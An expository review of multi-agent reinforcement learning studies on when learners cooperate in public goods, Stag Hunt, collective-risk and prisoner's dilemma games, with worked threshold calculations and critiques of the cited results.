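*Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates 10,000 agents on a square grid whose edges wrap around. Each agent starts a game with its four nearest neighbours and updates a private Q-table using only the payoff from that game. Before acting, it sees only whether those neighbours include more contributors than keepers, equal numbers of each, or fewer contributors. The agents are independent learners because they share no estimates or rewards, but they do react to their neighbours' last actions. The learning rate is 0.1, the discount factor 0.9 and the exploration rate 0.01.

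For comparison, the same grid held imitators, who tend to copy neighbours with higher payoffs. Contribution appeared at r = 4.59 (a ratio of 0.92) among imitators and at r = 3.29 (a ratio of 0.66) among Q-learners.

In a third population of Q-learners, which could also opt out for a fixed payoff of 1, the threshold fell to r = 2.02. Dividing this by five, which gives 0.40, is misleading because groups shrink when members opt out. A contributor whose neighbours have all opted out gets back its whole multiplied coin, for a net payoff of r − 1. This beats opting out once r is above 2, almost exactly where contribution appeared. In a pair, contributing also beats keeping the coin once r is above 2. So opting out helps partly by breaking up the large groups in which contributing is a losing choice.

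But between r = 2.13 and r = 2.50, a higher multiplier led to fewer contributors. A higher r also raises free riders' income, and in this range the learners' estimates for keeping overtook those for opting out. Zheng and colleagues argue that the resulting wavering made neighbours harder to predict and future rewards a less useful guide. Contribution in this range was highest at an intermediate discount factor, whereas elsewhere it rose with the discount factor.

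In the ordinary game without the exit option, learners kept contributing only if they had a low learning rate, which made them slower to forget past experience, and a high discount factor, which gave future rewards more weight.

### Why contribution starts below break-even

At r = 3.29, keeping a coin still earns 0.34 more than contributing it, whatever the neighbours do in that round. Imitators overcome this kind of disadvantage by forming clusters, in which contributors mostly meet each other. The Q-learners formed no visible clusters, and the few who contributed near the threshold were scattered across the grid.

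Zheng and colleagues trace the effect to agents whose neighbours mostly keep. If all four neighbours keep, contributing at r = 3.32 loses 0.34. If one of them contributes, contributing earns 0.33 and keeping earns 0.66, but keeping makes the neighbourhood more likely to return to a state where nobody earns anything. A patient learner therefore contributes from time to time. They also point out that contributors came to earn more on average than keepers, but this is weak evidence because a contributor's group always has at least one contributor and a keeper's group may have none. The effect of the discount factor γ is better evidence. It suggests that the learners take later rounds into account, because the false equilibrium of learners without memory does not depend on γ.

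A related model is precise enough to let us calculate the mechanism. In *Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also used groups of five on a grid, which they describe as a hypergraph, a network whose links join whole groups instead of pairs. Each agent again has its own Q-table and learns only from the group it starts. However, it sees more, namely its own last action in that group and the exact number of other members who contributed. It can also contribute in one of its groups and not in another.

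Suppose that one member of a group contributed last round and a second member kept. If the second now contributes while the first keeps, and they go on taking turns, the second loses 1 − r/n this round and gains r/n in the next. If everyone keeps instead, nobody earns anything. Taking turns is worth more when

r/n > 1 / (1 + γ).

With no concern for the future, the threshold is 1, the break-even point, and at γ = 0.9 it is 0.53. This condition is equivalent to the grim trigger condition from the two-player game, γ > c/b, with c = 1 − r/n and b = r/n. Exploration makes it slightly harder to meet because any of the four other members may break the pattern by accident, so γ has to be multiplied by (1 − ε/2)⁴. At an exploration rate of 0.01, the predicted threshold is 0.531, and Li and colleagues observed it at about 0.534, or r = 2.67. Raising the exploration rate to 0.1 would increase the threshold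 to 0.58, and lowering γ to 0.5 would increase it to 0.67.

At a ratio of about 0.803, or r = 4.02, contribution rose steeply a second time. The 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues and the abstract of the original paper describe both transitions as abrupt. But according to the analysis in the original paper, the first is continuous, with contribution growing gradually from zero.

Between the two transitions, the agents' time-averaged behaviour forms a chessboard pattern. Agents that contribute often sit next to agents that contribute rarely, and the rare contributors benefit from their neighbours' contributions. A grid whose edges wrap around cannot hold a complete chessboard if it has an odd number of cells per side, so Li and colleagues could measure the pattern's effect by comparing odd and even grids. The chessboard raised total contribution below the second transition and lowered it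 above, where its free riders kept contribution from becoming nearly universal.

### Policy gradients on the same kind of grid

Contribution below break-even disappeared when the algorithm changed. In *MAPPO-LCR*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained 40,000 agents on a grid with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy, and with its multi-agent version, MAPPO. The MAPPO agents are not independent. They share one policy network, which takes as input an agent's own last action, the number of contributors in its group and the share of contributors on the whole grid. During training, a central critic, a second network that estimates future rewards, receives every agent's action.

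In all 50 runs at each value of r, MAPPO ended with nobody contributing below r = 5 and everybody contributing above it. The switch came at a ratio of exactly 1, as it would for a gradient learner in a one-shot game, even though these agents had a discount factor of 0.99 and could see what their group did. A possible explanation is that MAPPO updates after every round and its critic gives a single value for the whole grid. Agents that contribute and agents that don't would then get the same estimate of future payoffs and differ only in their immediate payoff.

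PPO, which Yang and colleagues treat as independent learning, switched at the same point but varied more between runs. LMFPPO, another PPO variant, behaved similarly. *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026) reports that LMFPPO reached substantial cooperation only from r = 5.1, which is 1.02 times the group size of five, and that a second version with an added punishment term had a lower threshold.

At the break-even point, r = 5.0, an average of 42.5% of MAPPO agents contributed. Yang and colleagues attribute this to incomplete convergence after 1,000 iterations. More training might not have changed much, because both actions give the same payoff at this point and the learners have no better action to converge to.

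Yang and colleagues then added a bonus for having contributors in one's own group, and the threshold dropped to r = 4.4, a ratio of 0.88. An agent counts as a contributor in its own group, so contributing raises its bonus by 0.75 at the strength they chose. Each agent plays in five groups at once, and contributing in all of them lowers its game payoff by 5 − r. With the bonus, contributing should therefore raise its total reward once r exceeds 4.25, which is close to the observed switch between 4.3 and 4.4. The bonus had removed the dilemma from the agents' rewards, so they had not learned to cooperate in one.

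Randomness can produce a similar illusion. PPO usually includes an entropy term, which rewards the policy for staying unpredictable. At higher weights on this term, some agents contributed even when r was below 5, which Yang and colleagues describe as an escape from defection. But an idealised learner with an entropy weight of 0.1 would contribute 27% of the time at r = 4.9, where keeping earns only 0.1 more than contributing, because it is rewarded for randomising. The entropy term also slowed the move to full contribution when r was above 5.

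| Learners, in groups of five | Threshold r | r/n | What the agents share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Imitators** (Zheng and colleagues) | 4.59 | 0.92 | Sight of neighbours' payoffs |
| **Q-learners** (Zheng and colleagues) | 3.29 | 0.66 | Sight of neighbours' actions |
| **Q-learners on a hypergraph** (Li and colleagues) | 2.67, then 4.02 | 0.53, then 0.80 | Sight of group members' actions |
| **MAPPO** (Yang and colleagues) | 5.0 | 1.00 | Policy and critic |
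| **MAPPO with bonus** (Yang and colleagues) | 4.4 | 0.88 | Policy and critic, plus a reward for others' contributions |

### Populations that learn and reproduce

Mintz and Fu (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, took away the agents' view of their neighbours and added births and deaths. Each agent is a Q-learner without memory. It picks actions with probabilities that depend on its value estimates and on a "temperature", which makes its choices more random when higher. In every round each agent may die and be replaced by the offspring of another agent. Agents with higher average payoffs are more likely to reproduce. The agents learn independently, but reproduction depends on how payoffs compare across the population, much as imitation does.

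In one experiment, they switched reproduction off and let five agents learn for 500 rounds at a ratio of 0.9 (r = 4.5). The agents contributed 85% of the time with a high learning rate and a low discount factor, the settings at which contribution failed on Zheng and colleagues' grid.

Keeping is worth 0.1 more than contributing in this game, so at the simulations' temperature of 0.5, a learner with accurate estimates would contribute 45% of the time, not 85%. To reach 85%, it has to overrate contributing by almost a full coin. Mintz and Fu warn that learners can fix on a strategy before exploring enough when rewards are large relative to the temperature, and that seems the most likely explanation here. At a ratio of 1.1, where contributing is the better choice, a similar level of contribution appeared over a wider range of learning rates. It could therefore be hard to tell from the final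 contribution rates alone which population faced a dilemma.

In simulations with reproduction, a higher replacement rate raised contribution at some temperatures and made no difference at others. Raising the temperature first increased contribution and then pushed it towards 50%, the level expected when agents choose at random. Mintz and Fu also let the temperature evolve in a simplified mathematical version of the model. Selection favoured more exploration, less exploration or an intermediate level, depending on how the pot grew with each extra contributor.

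### Clusters that don't help

Clusters protect contributors in imitation models, which raises the question of whether independent learners would form them if they could move. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) put 640 agents on a ring of 64 patches. Of these, 448 always produce a shared resource at a cost to themselves and 192 never do. The agents learn only whether to stay, move left or move right. They learn independently, since each has a private Q-table, sees only its own patch and the two next to it, and learns from its own payoff. The model has no multiplier to vary, and because each agent's type is fixed, clustering changes where the contributors are but cannot increase their number.

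When only the contributors learned, they gathered strongly around patches rich in the resource, and total welfare fell from 2,199 under random movement to 1,759. Total production does not depend on where the contributors stand, so gathering raised the benefit from the resource only from 2,998 to 3,066, while the cost of crowding rose from 352 to 858. Each agent responded to its own crowding without taking into account how it crowded others.

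Zhang and Zhao then penalized agents for the crowding they imposed on others, applying the penalty only to the reward used for learning. When contributors and free riders learned at equal rates, the penalty raised welfare from 1,977 to 2,203, slightly above its level under random movement. When only contributors learned, it recovered about 63% of the lost welfare. Like the bonus in MAPPO, the penalty includes other agents' interests in the learner's reward, but it reduces clustering instead of encouraging contribution.

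When contributors learned four times as fast as free riders, the clusters became bands that travelled around the ring. The environment favours neither direction, but most agents came to prefer the same one. Averaging out each agent's preference between left and right almost eliminated the travel but left much of the clustering.

### When the group must reach a minimum

In the collective-risk dilemma, a group has to raise a minimum sum to be sure of avoiding a disaster. It is a threshold game, like the public goods game that pays out only above a minimum total. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that total welfare in such a game is highest when exactly the required number of players contribute, since further contributions add no benefit. In the linear game with r above 1, by contrast, every additional contribution raises total welfare.

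Suppose two players have 10 coins each, and each can pay 1 coin to prevent a disaster. If both pay, the disaster cannot happen. Otherwise it strikes with probability 0.3 and takes 70% of what each player has left. The expected numbers of coins are:

| Risk of 0.3 | Partner contributes | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 9, 9 | 7.11, 7.9 |
| **Keep** | 7.9, 7.11 | 7.9, 7.9 |

This is a Stag Hunt. Both contributing and both keeping are equilibria, and contributing alone is the worst outcome. A player loses 0.79 by wrongly trusting the partner and 1.1 by wrongly distrusting them, so the critical belief is 0.79/1.89, or 0.42. The risk now does what the payoff for hunting alone did in the original Stag Hunt. For plain gradient learners, the straight dividing line from the proofs gives these shares:

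| Risk of disaster | Critical belief (p\*) | Share of starting points that lead to contributing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None, keeping is always better | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 99% |

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) also makes the general point that the risk of collective failure can turn a defection trap into a coordination problem.

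Larger groups add free-riding to the Stag Hunt's coordination problem. In *Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners under Wealth Inequality and Collective Risks*, Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2021) drew groups of six at random from a population of 200. Each player can give 10% of its wealth, and three contributions of average size avert the disaster. Rewards follow the logarithm of wealth, so contributing lowers a player's reward by 0.105, and missing the target at a risk of 0.3 lowers it by 0.361 on average. If everyone has the same wealth, a contribution changes the outcome only when exactly two of the other five players contribute, and it raises the contributor's expected reward when the chance of this is above 0.105/0.361, or 29%.

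If the others each contribute with the same probability, that condition holds when the probability is between 28% and 53%. Outside this range, a player does better not to contribute. Below it, the group will probably fail even if the player contributes, as in the Stag Hunt, while above it the group will probably succeed anyway, so the player can free-ride. Raising the risk to 0.5 widens the range to between 18% and 66%.

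The learners in this study are strictly independent. Each keeps a score for each action, updates it from its own rewards, and observes nothing about the other players. The learners also meet different players in each game, so they cannot take turns with a familiar one. Groups reached the target more often as the risk rose.

Unequal wealth made success less likely. In the unequal population, the richest 20% held half the wealth, so each rich player had four times as much as each poor one. One rich and one poor contribution were enough to reach the target, but the roughly one in four groups without rich players needed five of their six members to contribute. At a risk of 0.3, poor players contributed 41% of the time, so only 4.5% of these groups succeeded. Merhej and colleagues calculate that this low success rate alone reduced the overall rate by 24 percentage points. Varying group size from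 two to ten players had little effect. A larger group needs more people to coordinate, but it is also less likely to consist only of poor players.

Merhej and colleagues compared the learners with the best equilibrium in which all rich players follow one strategy and all poor players another. Whenever there was a real dilemma, the rich always contributed in that equilibrium and the poor did so at most 40% of the time. The learners shared the burden more evenly, with the rich contributing 60–80% of the time and the poor 40–50%, but they reached the target less often. At a risk of 0.1, where contributing costs the group more than it saves, the learners reached the target too often.

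The update rule probably explains both errors. After each game, a learner adds its reward to the score of the action it took and shrinks both scores by 0.1%. Rewards in this game are never positive, so taking an action lowers its score and makes the learner more likely to choose the other one. The scores balance when the total losses from the two actions are about equal, even if one action loses less per game. At a risk of 0.3, if the rich contribute 60% of the time and the poor 41%, a poor player loses about 0.28 in a game when it contributes and 0.21 when it keeps. A good learner would stop contributing, but this rule leads a poor player to contribute about 43% of the time. That is close to the 41% that Merhej and colleagues found, so the apparent generosity of the poor is mostly a result of the algorithm.

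The coordination problem is sharper in a game from Mintz and Fu, where five players get nothing from the pot unless at least three contribute. Their Q-learners locked into one action at a low temperature but never settled when the temperature was doubled.

### What moves a threshold

Sweeping the multiplier is a good way to show how one kind of learner responds to incentives when everything else stays fixed. It is much less reliable for comparing learners from different studies, because thresholds also depend on details unrelated to the incentive to contribute.

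The imitators show this best, since all three grid studies used the same rule for copying neighbours as a baseline. Zheng and colleagues found a threshold of 4.59 for imitators, which rose to 4.80 when all agents updated at once. Li and colleagues also found 4.80. Yang and colleagues found only 3.7, a ratio of 0.74, but they started with all the contributors in one half of the grid, which gives imitators a cluster from the outset, and added up payoffs over five groups. These choices reverse the ranking of the algorithms. In the other two studies, Q-learners started contributing at much lower multipliers than imitators, but in the study by Yang and colleagues, 76% of imitators contributed at r = 4.4, compared with slightly under half of Q-learners.

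What agents can observe also seems to matter. With the same learning rate, discount factor and exploration rate, Li and colleagues' Q-learners began contributing at a ratio of 0.53 and Zheng and colleagues' at 0.66. An agent that sees only the majority action cannot tell one contributing neighbour from none, and the turn-taking that starts cooperation on the hypergraph depends on that distinction. But the hypergraph agents could also choose separately in each group, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of observation.

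The conclusion can depend on when training stops. In the range of moderate contribution, Li and colleagues saw contribution collapse after about 10,000 steps and then recover, and they let each population run for 10 billion steps before measuring it. An experimenter who stopped during the collapse would have reported that these learners do not cooperate. In Zhang and Zhao's experiments, welfare after 200 training episodes was 1,977 when both types learned at equal rates and 1,759 when only contributors learned. Late in a run of 1,600 episodes, welfare was lower with equal rates, at 1,587 against 1,731. At one pair of learning rates, travelling bands were present in every run after 200 episodes but came and went as training continued.

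A threshold also doesn't show how many agents contribute. Only about 13% of Zheng and colleagues' imitators contributed at r = 4.60, just above their threshold, while MAPPO agents went from none contributing to all contributing when r rose by 0.2. Many agents can fail to contribute even when there is no dilemma. At r = 6, contributing was the better choice for every agent on Yang and colleagues' grid, yet no more than 60% of their Q-learners contributed. Low contribution at r = 4 could come from the same poor learning, so a sweep needs some values above r = n, where contributing is the best action, to show whether the learners can find it.

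## When payoffs are random or the multiplier is misread

Almost all the learners described so far trained on one fixed payoff table, so the same actions always brought the same rewards. When rewards are random, a learner in the Stag Hunt may avoid stag because its rewards vary a lot, even if they are good on average. In the public goods game, a player who misreads the multiplier cannot tell whether contributing is a sacrifice. Exploration and learning from small samples also add randomness, which can move a pair out of a bad equilibrium.

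### Random payoffs and attitudes to risk

Suppose a joint stag hunt in the running game gives a reward of 4 or 0 with equal chance instead of always 2. The average is the same, so a learner that compares exact averages still prefers stag whenever its partner hunts stag with probability above 2/3. The noise changes this threshold, p\*, only for a learner that also reacts to the spread of its rewards.

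Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, describe such a learner with a single number β. It values a random reward R at

(1/β) × ln(average of e^(βR)).

The learner is risk-seeking when β is positive, because high rewards dominate the average, and risk-averse when β is negative, because low rewards dominate. As β approaches zero, the formula approaches the ordinary average, and for small β it is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance.

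The payoff table in their model is fixed, so the only risk is what the partner will do. For the running game, their general formula for the critical belief becomes

p\* = (e^β − e^(−β)) / (e^(2β) − e^(−β)).

Stag is the better choice when the partner plays it with a probability above about 0.33 for a risk-seeking learner (β = 1), 0.67 for a learner that ignores risk, and 0.91 for a risk-averse learner (β = −1). If both learners start out equally likely to play stag or hare, a risk-seeking pair therefore moves towards stag, while a pair that ignores risk moves towards hare.

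Mohammadi and colleagues prove that players' attitude to risk also determines which equilibrium a single population selects in the very long run, when mistakes are rare. In the running game, a large population of players who err at a fixed rate switches from hare to stag once β exceeds about 0.48, where p\* falls below one half. If players make a mistake less often the more payoff it loses them, as under the logit choice rule, a similar calculation gives a threshold of about 0.72. Risk aversion can switch the population from stag to hare. With a lone-hunter payoff of 0.5 and a fixed error rate, ordinary players select stag, but players with β below about −0.96 select hare.

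Changes like this can shift any Stag Hunt toward either equilibrium, because hare has the higher worst-case payoff and stag has the higher best-case payoff. An equilibrium is robust to changes in β only if its action pays at least as much as the alternative in both the worst and best cases.

The formula extends easily to random payoffs. The term e^(2β), which stands for the joint stag hunt, becomes an average over the possible payoffs. The critical beliefs are then:

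| | Joint stag pays 2 | Joint stag pays 3 or 1 | Joint stag pays 4 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk-seeking (β = 1)** | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| **Indifferent to risk (β = 0)** | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **Risk-averse (β = −1)** | 0.91 | 0.94 | Never hunts stag |

In the last cell, the learner values a joint hunt at about 0.68, less than the certain 1 from hare. It would choose hare even if its partner were sure to hunt stag, so joint stag is no longer an equilibrium for two such learners.

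β = −1 is not a mild dislike of risk in this game, and its strength depends on the units. If every payoff were ten times larger, β would have to be ten times smaller to describe the same behaviour. Ordinary Q-learning has no β in any case, so it is less obvious that it should care about risk.

### Why ordinary learners avoid variable rewards

Haupt and Narayanan (2022) show in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* that ε-greedy learners behave as if they were risk-averse. When two actions have the same average reward, such a learner tends to settle on the one whose rewards vary less.

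The running game shows why. If a Q-learner's partner hunts stag in exactly two thirds of rounds, stag and hare are both worth 1 on average. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0, the learner's estimate for hare stays at 1, while its estimate for stag drifts above and below 1 as hunts succeed and fail. When the stag estimate is too high, the learner hunts stag in 95% of rounds and soon meets enough failures to correct it. An underestimate lasts 19 times as long, because the learner then hunts stag in only 5% of rounds. As a result, the learner favours hare in about 95% of rounds, even though its stag estimate is above 1 after about half of all stag hunts.

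So the partner has to hunt stag more often than p\* implies. The next table gives the approximate share of rounds in which the partner must hunt stag before this learner favours stag at least half the time.

| | Joint stag pays 2 | Joint stag pays 4 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact averages** | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **α = 0.01** | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| **α = 0.1** | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Noise that leaves the average payoff unchanged therefore still affects an ordinary Q-learner. The effect is larger at a high learning rate, because the learner averages over fewer rounds and its estimate strays further. These figures assume a partner with a fixed strategy. With two learners the effect should be stronger, since each one's switch to hare makes the other's attempts at stag fail more often.

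Waldner and colleagues, whose ordinary Q-learners settled on hare, also tested learners based on prospect theory, a model of human choice in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. These learners weigh losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, which should favour hare. If the reference point is 1 and the partner is equally likely to choose stag or hare, stag (payoff 3 or 0) is worth about −0.2 to such a learner and hare (payoff 2 or 1) is worth 0.5, before any adjustment of the probabilities.

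Instead, in the game without memory, pairs of prospect-theory learners reached stag under two of the three rules for setting the reference point and played an even mix of stag and hare under the third. Loss aversion can hardly be the cause, because the prospect-theory adjustment changed at most about 0.4% of choices.

I suspect the cause is instead how the prospect-theory learners kept their estimates. They kept a separate estimate for each combination of their own action and their partner's, so a failed hunt never lowered their estimate for hunting stag together. They also tracked how often their partner hunted stag, even in rounds when they hunted hare themselves, so they could notice a partner becoming more reliable without risking a stag hunt. Both required seeing the partner's actions, which a strictly independent learner does not see.

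### Learners that discount bad outcomes

An independent learner can also reduce the bias by reacting less to bad rewards. *Hysteretic Q-Learning* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2007) proposes a high learning rate when a reward is better than expected and a low one when it is worse. The idea is that a joint action's failure is often due more to an inexperienced partner than to the action itself.

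If the learning rate for bad news is k times the rate for good news, the stag estimate in the running example settles above 1 on average when the partner hunts stag with probability above 2k / (1 + 2k). This threshold is the usual 2/3 at k = 1, but falls to 1/2 at k = 0.5 and 0.17 at k = 0.1.

Lenient learning, from *Lenient Learners in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Panait, Sullivan and Luke, 2006), gets a similar effect by ignoring low rewards early in training. In a simple version, the learner collects several rewards for an action and learns only from the highest. If it uses the highest of three, stag looks better than hare once the partner hunts stag with probability above 0.31.

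Both methods work poorly when payoffs are random, because the learner can't tell whether a low payoff came from an unreliable partner or bad luck. An action that yields 3 or −3 with equal chance averages zero, but a hysteretic learner with k = 0.1 would value it at about 2.5 and prefer it to a guaranteed hare.

These methods also don't help in the public goods game. Optimism about the partner raises the estimates for contributing and keeping by the same amount, so at r = 1.5 the estimate for keeping is still higher by 1. The methods can overcome fear of a partner's failure, but they don't change the incentive to free-ride.

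Extreme payoffs may be a special case. According to the review by Zheng and colleagues, Wang and co-workers added Lévy noise to the payoffs of reinforcement learners in the prisoner's dilemma. Lévy noise is heavy-tailed, so very large shocks occur far more often than under Gaussian noise. It raised cooperation by giving cooperative actions higher Q-values, whereas Gaussian noise did not. One huge payoff can dominate a learner's estimate for a long time, while ordinary noise averages out, so it makes sense that heavy tails change behaviour. It is less clear why they would favour cooperation, since the shocks can affect the payoff of either action.

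### Ten agents and a range of multipliers

In a public goods game, the most important thing to know is whether the multiplier r is above or below the number of players. Orzan and colleagues tested what happens when agents have to learn this for many multipliers at once, and then when they observe only a noisy value of the multiplier.

The pool had ten agents with 4 coins each. In every training epoch, two randomly chosen agents played 200 rounds at a randomly drawn multiplier, r, and then updated their estimates. Training lasted 10,000 epochs, and the results are averages over 20 runs. The agents saw the multiplier but no past moves, so they could not reward or punish a partner. With two players, contributing raises an agent's own payoff only when r is above 2.

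Tabular Q-learners, which keep a separate pair of estimates for each multiplier, trained on r = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3.5. They learned the self-interested choice at each value, contributing at 3.5 and keeping at the other three. Deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a small neural network (here, one hidden layer of four units), trained on the whole range from 0.5 to 3.5. They contributed 98% of the time at r = 3.5 and almost never at 0.5 or 1, but they also contributed 78% of the time at r = 1.5, where keeping earns one more coin than contributing.

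Orzan and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. The first is that deep Q-networks are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The second is that the range of multipliers where contributing is best for everybody (2 to 3.5) is wider than the range where it harms both the group and the contributor (0.5 to 1), so they think it has more influence on the mixed-motive games in between.

The second reason is weaker than it looks. A self-interested learner should keep its coins when the multiplier r is below 2 and contribute them when it is above 2, which splits the training range into equal halves. The potential losses and gains are also equal, since contributing loses 3 coins at r = 0.5 and gains 3 at r = 3.5.

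The network uses the same few weights for both multipliers, so success at 3.5 can affect its choice at 1.5. This cannot happen in the table, where each entry is learned separately. These agents also used a discount factor of 0.99, so the network has to detect a difference of one coin between two long-run values of at least 400 each, and a small error in the fit can reverse their ranking.

The comparison also changed both the type of learner and the multipliers used in training. The tabular learners trained on four multipliers, three of which favoured keeping, whereas the networks trained on a continuous range. Training the networks on the same four values would show whether the network or the range caused the difference in results.

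### Reading the multiplier through noise

Orzan and colleagues then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the multiplier that each agent saw, and set negative readings to zero. This noise is large relative to the multiplier's range of 3. An agent that reads 3.5 should expect a true multiplier of about 2.26, so contributing gains it about half a coin on average, compared with 3 coins if the reading were exact.

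With noise, contribution fell from 0.98 to 0.40 at r = 3.5 and from 0.78 to 0.16 at r = 1.5, but rose slightly at the two lowest multipliers. At r = 3.5, two agents that contribute at these rates earn about 13.8 coins each per round without noise and 8 with it.

Some of the drop is unavoidable, because an agent with poor information has to make mistakes. A benchmark that Orzan and colleagues do not report is easy to calculate. True multipliers spread evenly around 2 and the noise is symmetric, so a self-interested agent does best by contributing whenever its reading is above 2. This holds whatever the partner does. If the agents' readings are as noisy in testing as in training, the rates compare as follows:

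| True multiplier | Networks, exact reading | Networks, noisy reading | Best response to noisy reading (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| **1.0** | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| **1.5** | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| **3.5** | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

At r = 3.5, noise alone accounts for a drop in contributions to 0.77, and learning accounts for the further drop to 0.40. At every multiplier, the networks contributed much less than the benchmark, as though their threshold for contributing were a reading between 3 and 4 instead of 2.

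The ε-greedy learner's aversion to variable rewards is a plausible cause. When the partner keeps its coins, keeping always pays 4, while contributing pays anything from 1 to 7 depending on the true multiplier. For an agent that cannot see the multiplier well, this variation is noise, and a few low payoffs can stop it from contributing for a long time. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the cause may instead be that a network of four units fits noisy data badly.

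At r = 1.5, contribution fell by 62 percentage points, but the starting level was already a mistake for a self-interested agent. The benchmark's perfect learner would instead increase its contribution, from 0 with an exact reading of the multiplier to 0.40 with a noisy one. Misreading the multiplier can therefore help a group in a real dilemma, because some players contribute in the belief that it will raise their own payoff.

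### What reputation and intrinsic rewards restore

Orzan and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, every agent has a good or bad reputation that its partner can see. An agent gets a good reputation by contributing when its partner's reputation is good, or by keeping its coins when its partner's is bad. Otherwise, it gets a bad reputation. When the true multiplier is below 1 and contributing helps nobody, reputations don't change.

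The second remedy is an intrinsic reward, which an agent gives itself. The agent calculates the payoff it would get from playing against a copy of itself at the multiplier it has read. This hypothetical payoff makes up 90% of its reward, and the actual payoff makes up the other 10%.

With noisy readings, contribution changed like this:

| True multiplier | No remedy | Reputation | Intrinsic reward | Both |
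|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| **1.0** | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| **1.5** | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| **3.5** | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Both remedies raised contribution at every multiplier, including 0.5, where each contribution makes the pair poorer. The gains at high multipliers were much larger than the loss at 0.5. Averaged over the four multipliers, the noise cut earnings from about 6.8 coins per round to 5.0, and the intrinsic reward raised them to 6.0.

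The rates with the intrinsic reward are close to the self-interested benchmark, but this is mostly a coincidence. Against a copy of itself, an agent earns 4r by contributing and 4 by keeping, so it should contribute whenever its reading of the multiplier is above about 1. An agent following this rule would contribute about 60% of the time at r = 1.5 and 89% at r = 3.5. The learners again contributed less often than would maximize their reward, which happened to offset much of the reward's bias toward contributing.

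When the agents read the multiplier exactly, there was less for reputation and the intrinsic reward to correct. At r = 1.5, reputation moved the tabular learners from keeping to contributing, and the intrinsic reward raised their contribution rate to 51%. For the networks, reputation raised contribution at r = 1.5, while the intrinsic reward made no clear difference.

The reputation rule requires someone to know the true multiplier, r, because the rule is turned off when r is below 1. If all the players misread r, it is not obvious who would know its true value.

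Orzan and colleagues also replaced some learners with "steering agents", which do not learn and contribute whenever they read a multiplier of at least 1 and their partner has a good reputation. When steering agents made up half the pool, contribution under the reputation system rose to 0.64 at r = 1.5 and 0.83 at r = 3.5, but also to 0.34 at r = 0.5. Adding the intrinsic reward lowered contribution at r = 0.5 to 0.15.

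The results for pools with even more steering agents are hard to interpret. With 90% steering agents, contribution at r = 1 was 0.98. But under the stated rule, a steering agent keeps its coins when its reading is below 1, and half of all readings at r = 1 are. Either the measure excludes steering agents, or they saw better readings than the description implies.

### Learning from small batches

Even when payoffs are fixed and learners read r correctly, they see only a sample of what their partners do. Geng and colleagues studied how sample size affects escape from hare. Their learners play a batch of B rounds, average the outcomes, and make one update. Smaller batches make the updates noisier.

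In their Stag Hunt, hunting stag pays 4 if both players do it and 0 if only one does. Hunting hare pays 2 if the other player hunts stag and 1 if both hunt hare. Stag has the higher expected payoff when the other player hunts stag with probability above 1/3 (the critical belief), so it is risk-dominant. Learners that started at hare moved to stag sooner when the batches were smaller.

The noise that lets them switch to stag comes from accidental joint hunts. While both players favour hare, each tries stag only when exploring, and nearly all of these attempts fail. Occasionally both explore stag in the same round and earn 4. In a small batch, one such success can make up enough of the evidence about stag to raise its estimated payoff above hare's, but in a large batch the failures outweigh it.

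Geng and colleagues derive how quickly switches between hare and stag become rarer as the batch size B grows, assuming exploration is rare. At their learning rate of 0.1, the rate of leaving hare shrinks roughly as e^(−0.6B) and the rate of leaving stag roughly as e^(−40B), so these learners spend most of their time at stag.

They also report that agents in the degrading public goods game move to cooperation faster on sparser networks, where each agent collects fewer samples between updates. Having few neighbours helps here because it makes learning noisier, whereas imitators gain from clustering.

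The Stag Hunt result does not carry over directly to independent learners because its two players share one table of estimates, as Bertrand and colleagues' players do. The two players therefore switch to stag together.

This can change which equilibrium is selected. Suppose hare's payoff against a stag hunter in the running game were 1.5, which would raise the critical belief to 0.8. The mistake-counting proofs then select hare, but the formula for the shared table selects stag because it gives e^(−4.4B) for leaving hare and e^(−10B) for leaving stag. Two separate learners would have to switch one at a time.

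### Fluctuations in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2022) provides better evidence for separate learners. Two agents, each with its own table, play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and remember the last round. In one of the two versions, the payoffs have the same structure as a two-player public goods game at r = 1.67. Barfuss and Meylahn measured how often pairs reached win-stay lose-shift, the one cooperative equilibrium that survives occasional mistakes, as they added the components of learning one at a time.

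The first agents tested knew their partner's current strategy exactly and switched straight to the best reply. At most 1.6% of starting strategies led these pairs to win-stay lose-shift. Agents with the same information that moved only part of the way toward the best reply at each update reached cooperation from 40–50% of starting strategies when their learning and exploration rates were below 0.1.

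Finally, Barfuss and Meylahn removed the perfect information and had the agents learn from batches of 2,048 or 4,096 actual rounds. The share of pairs playing win-stay lose-shift rose above 80%. The incentives were the same as in the previous step, so random fluctuations in the agents' experience must have moved many pairs out of defection.

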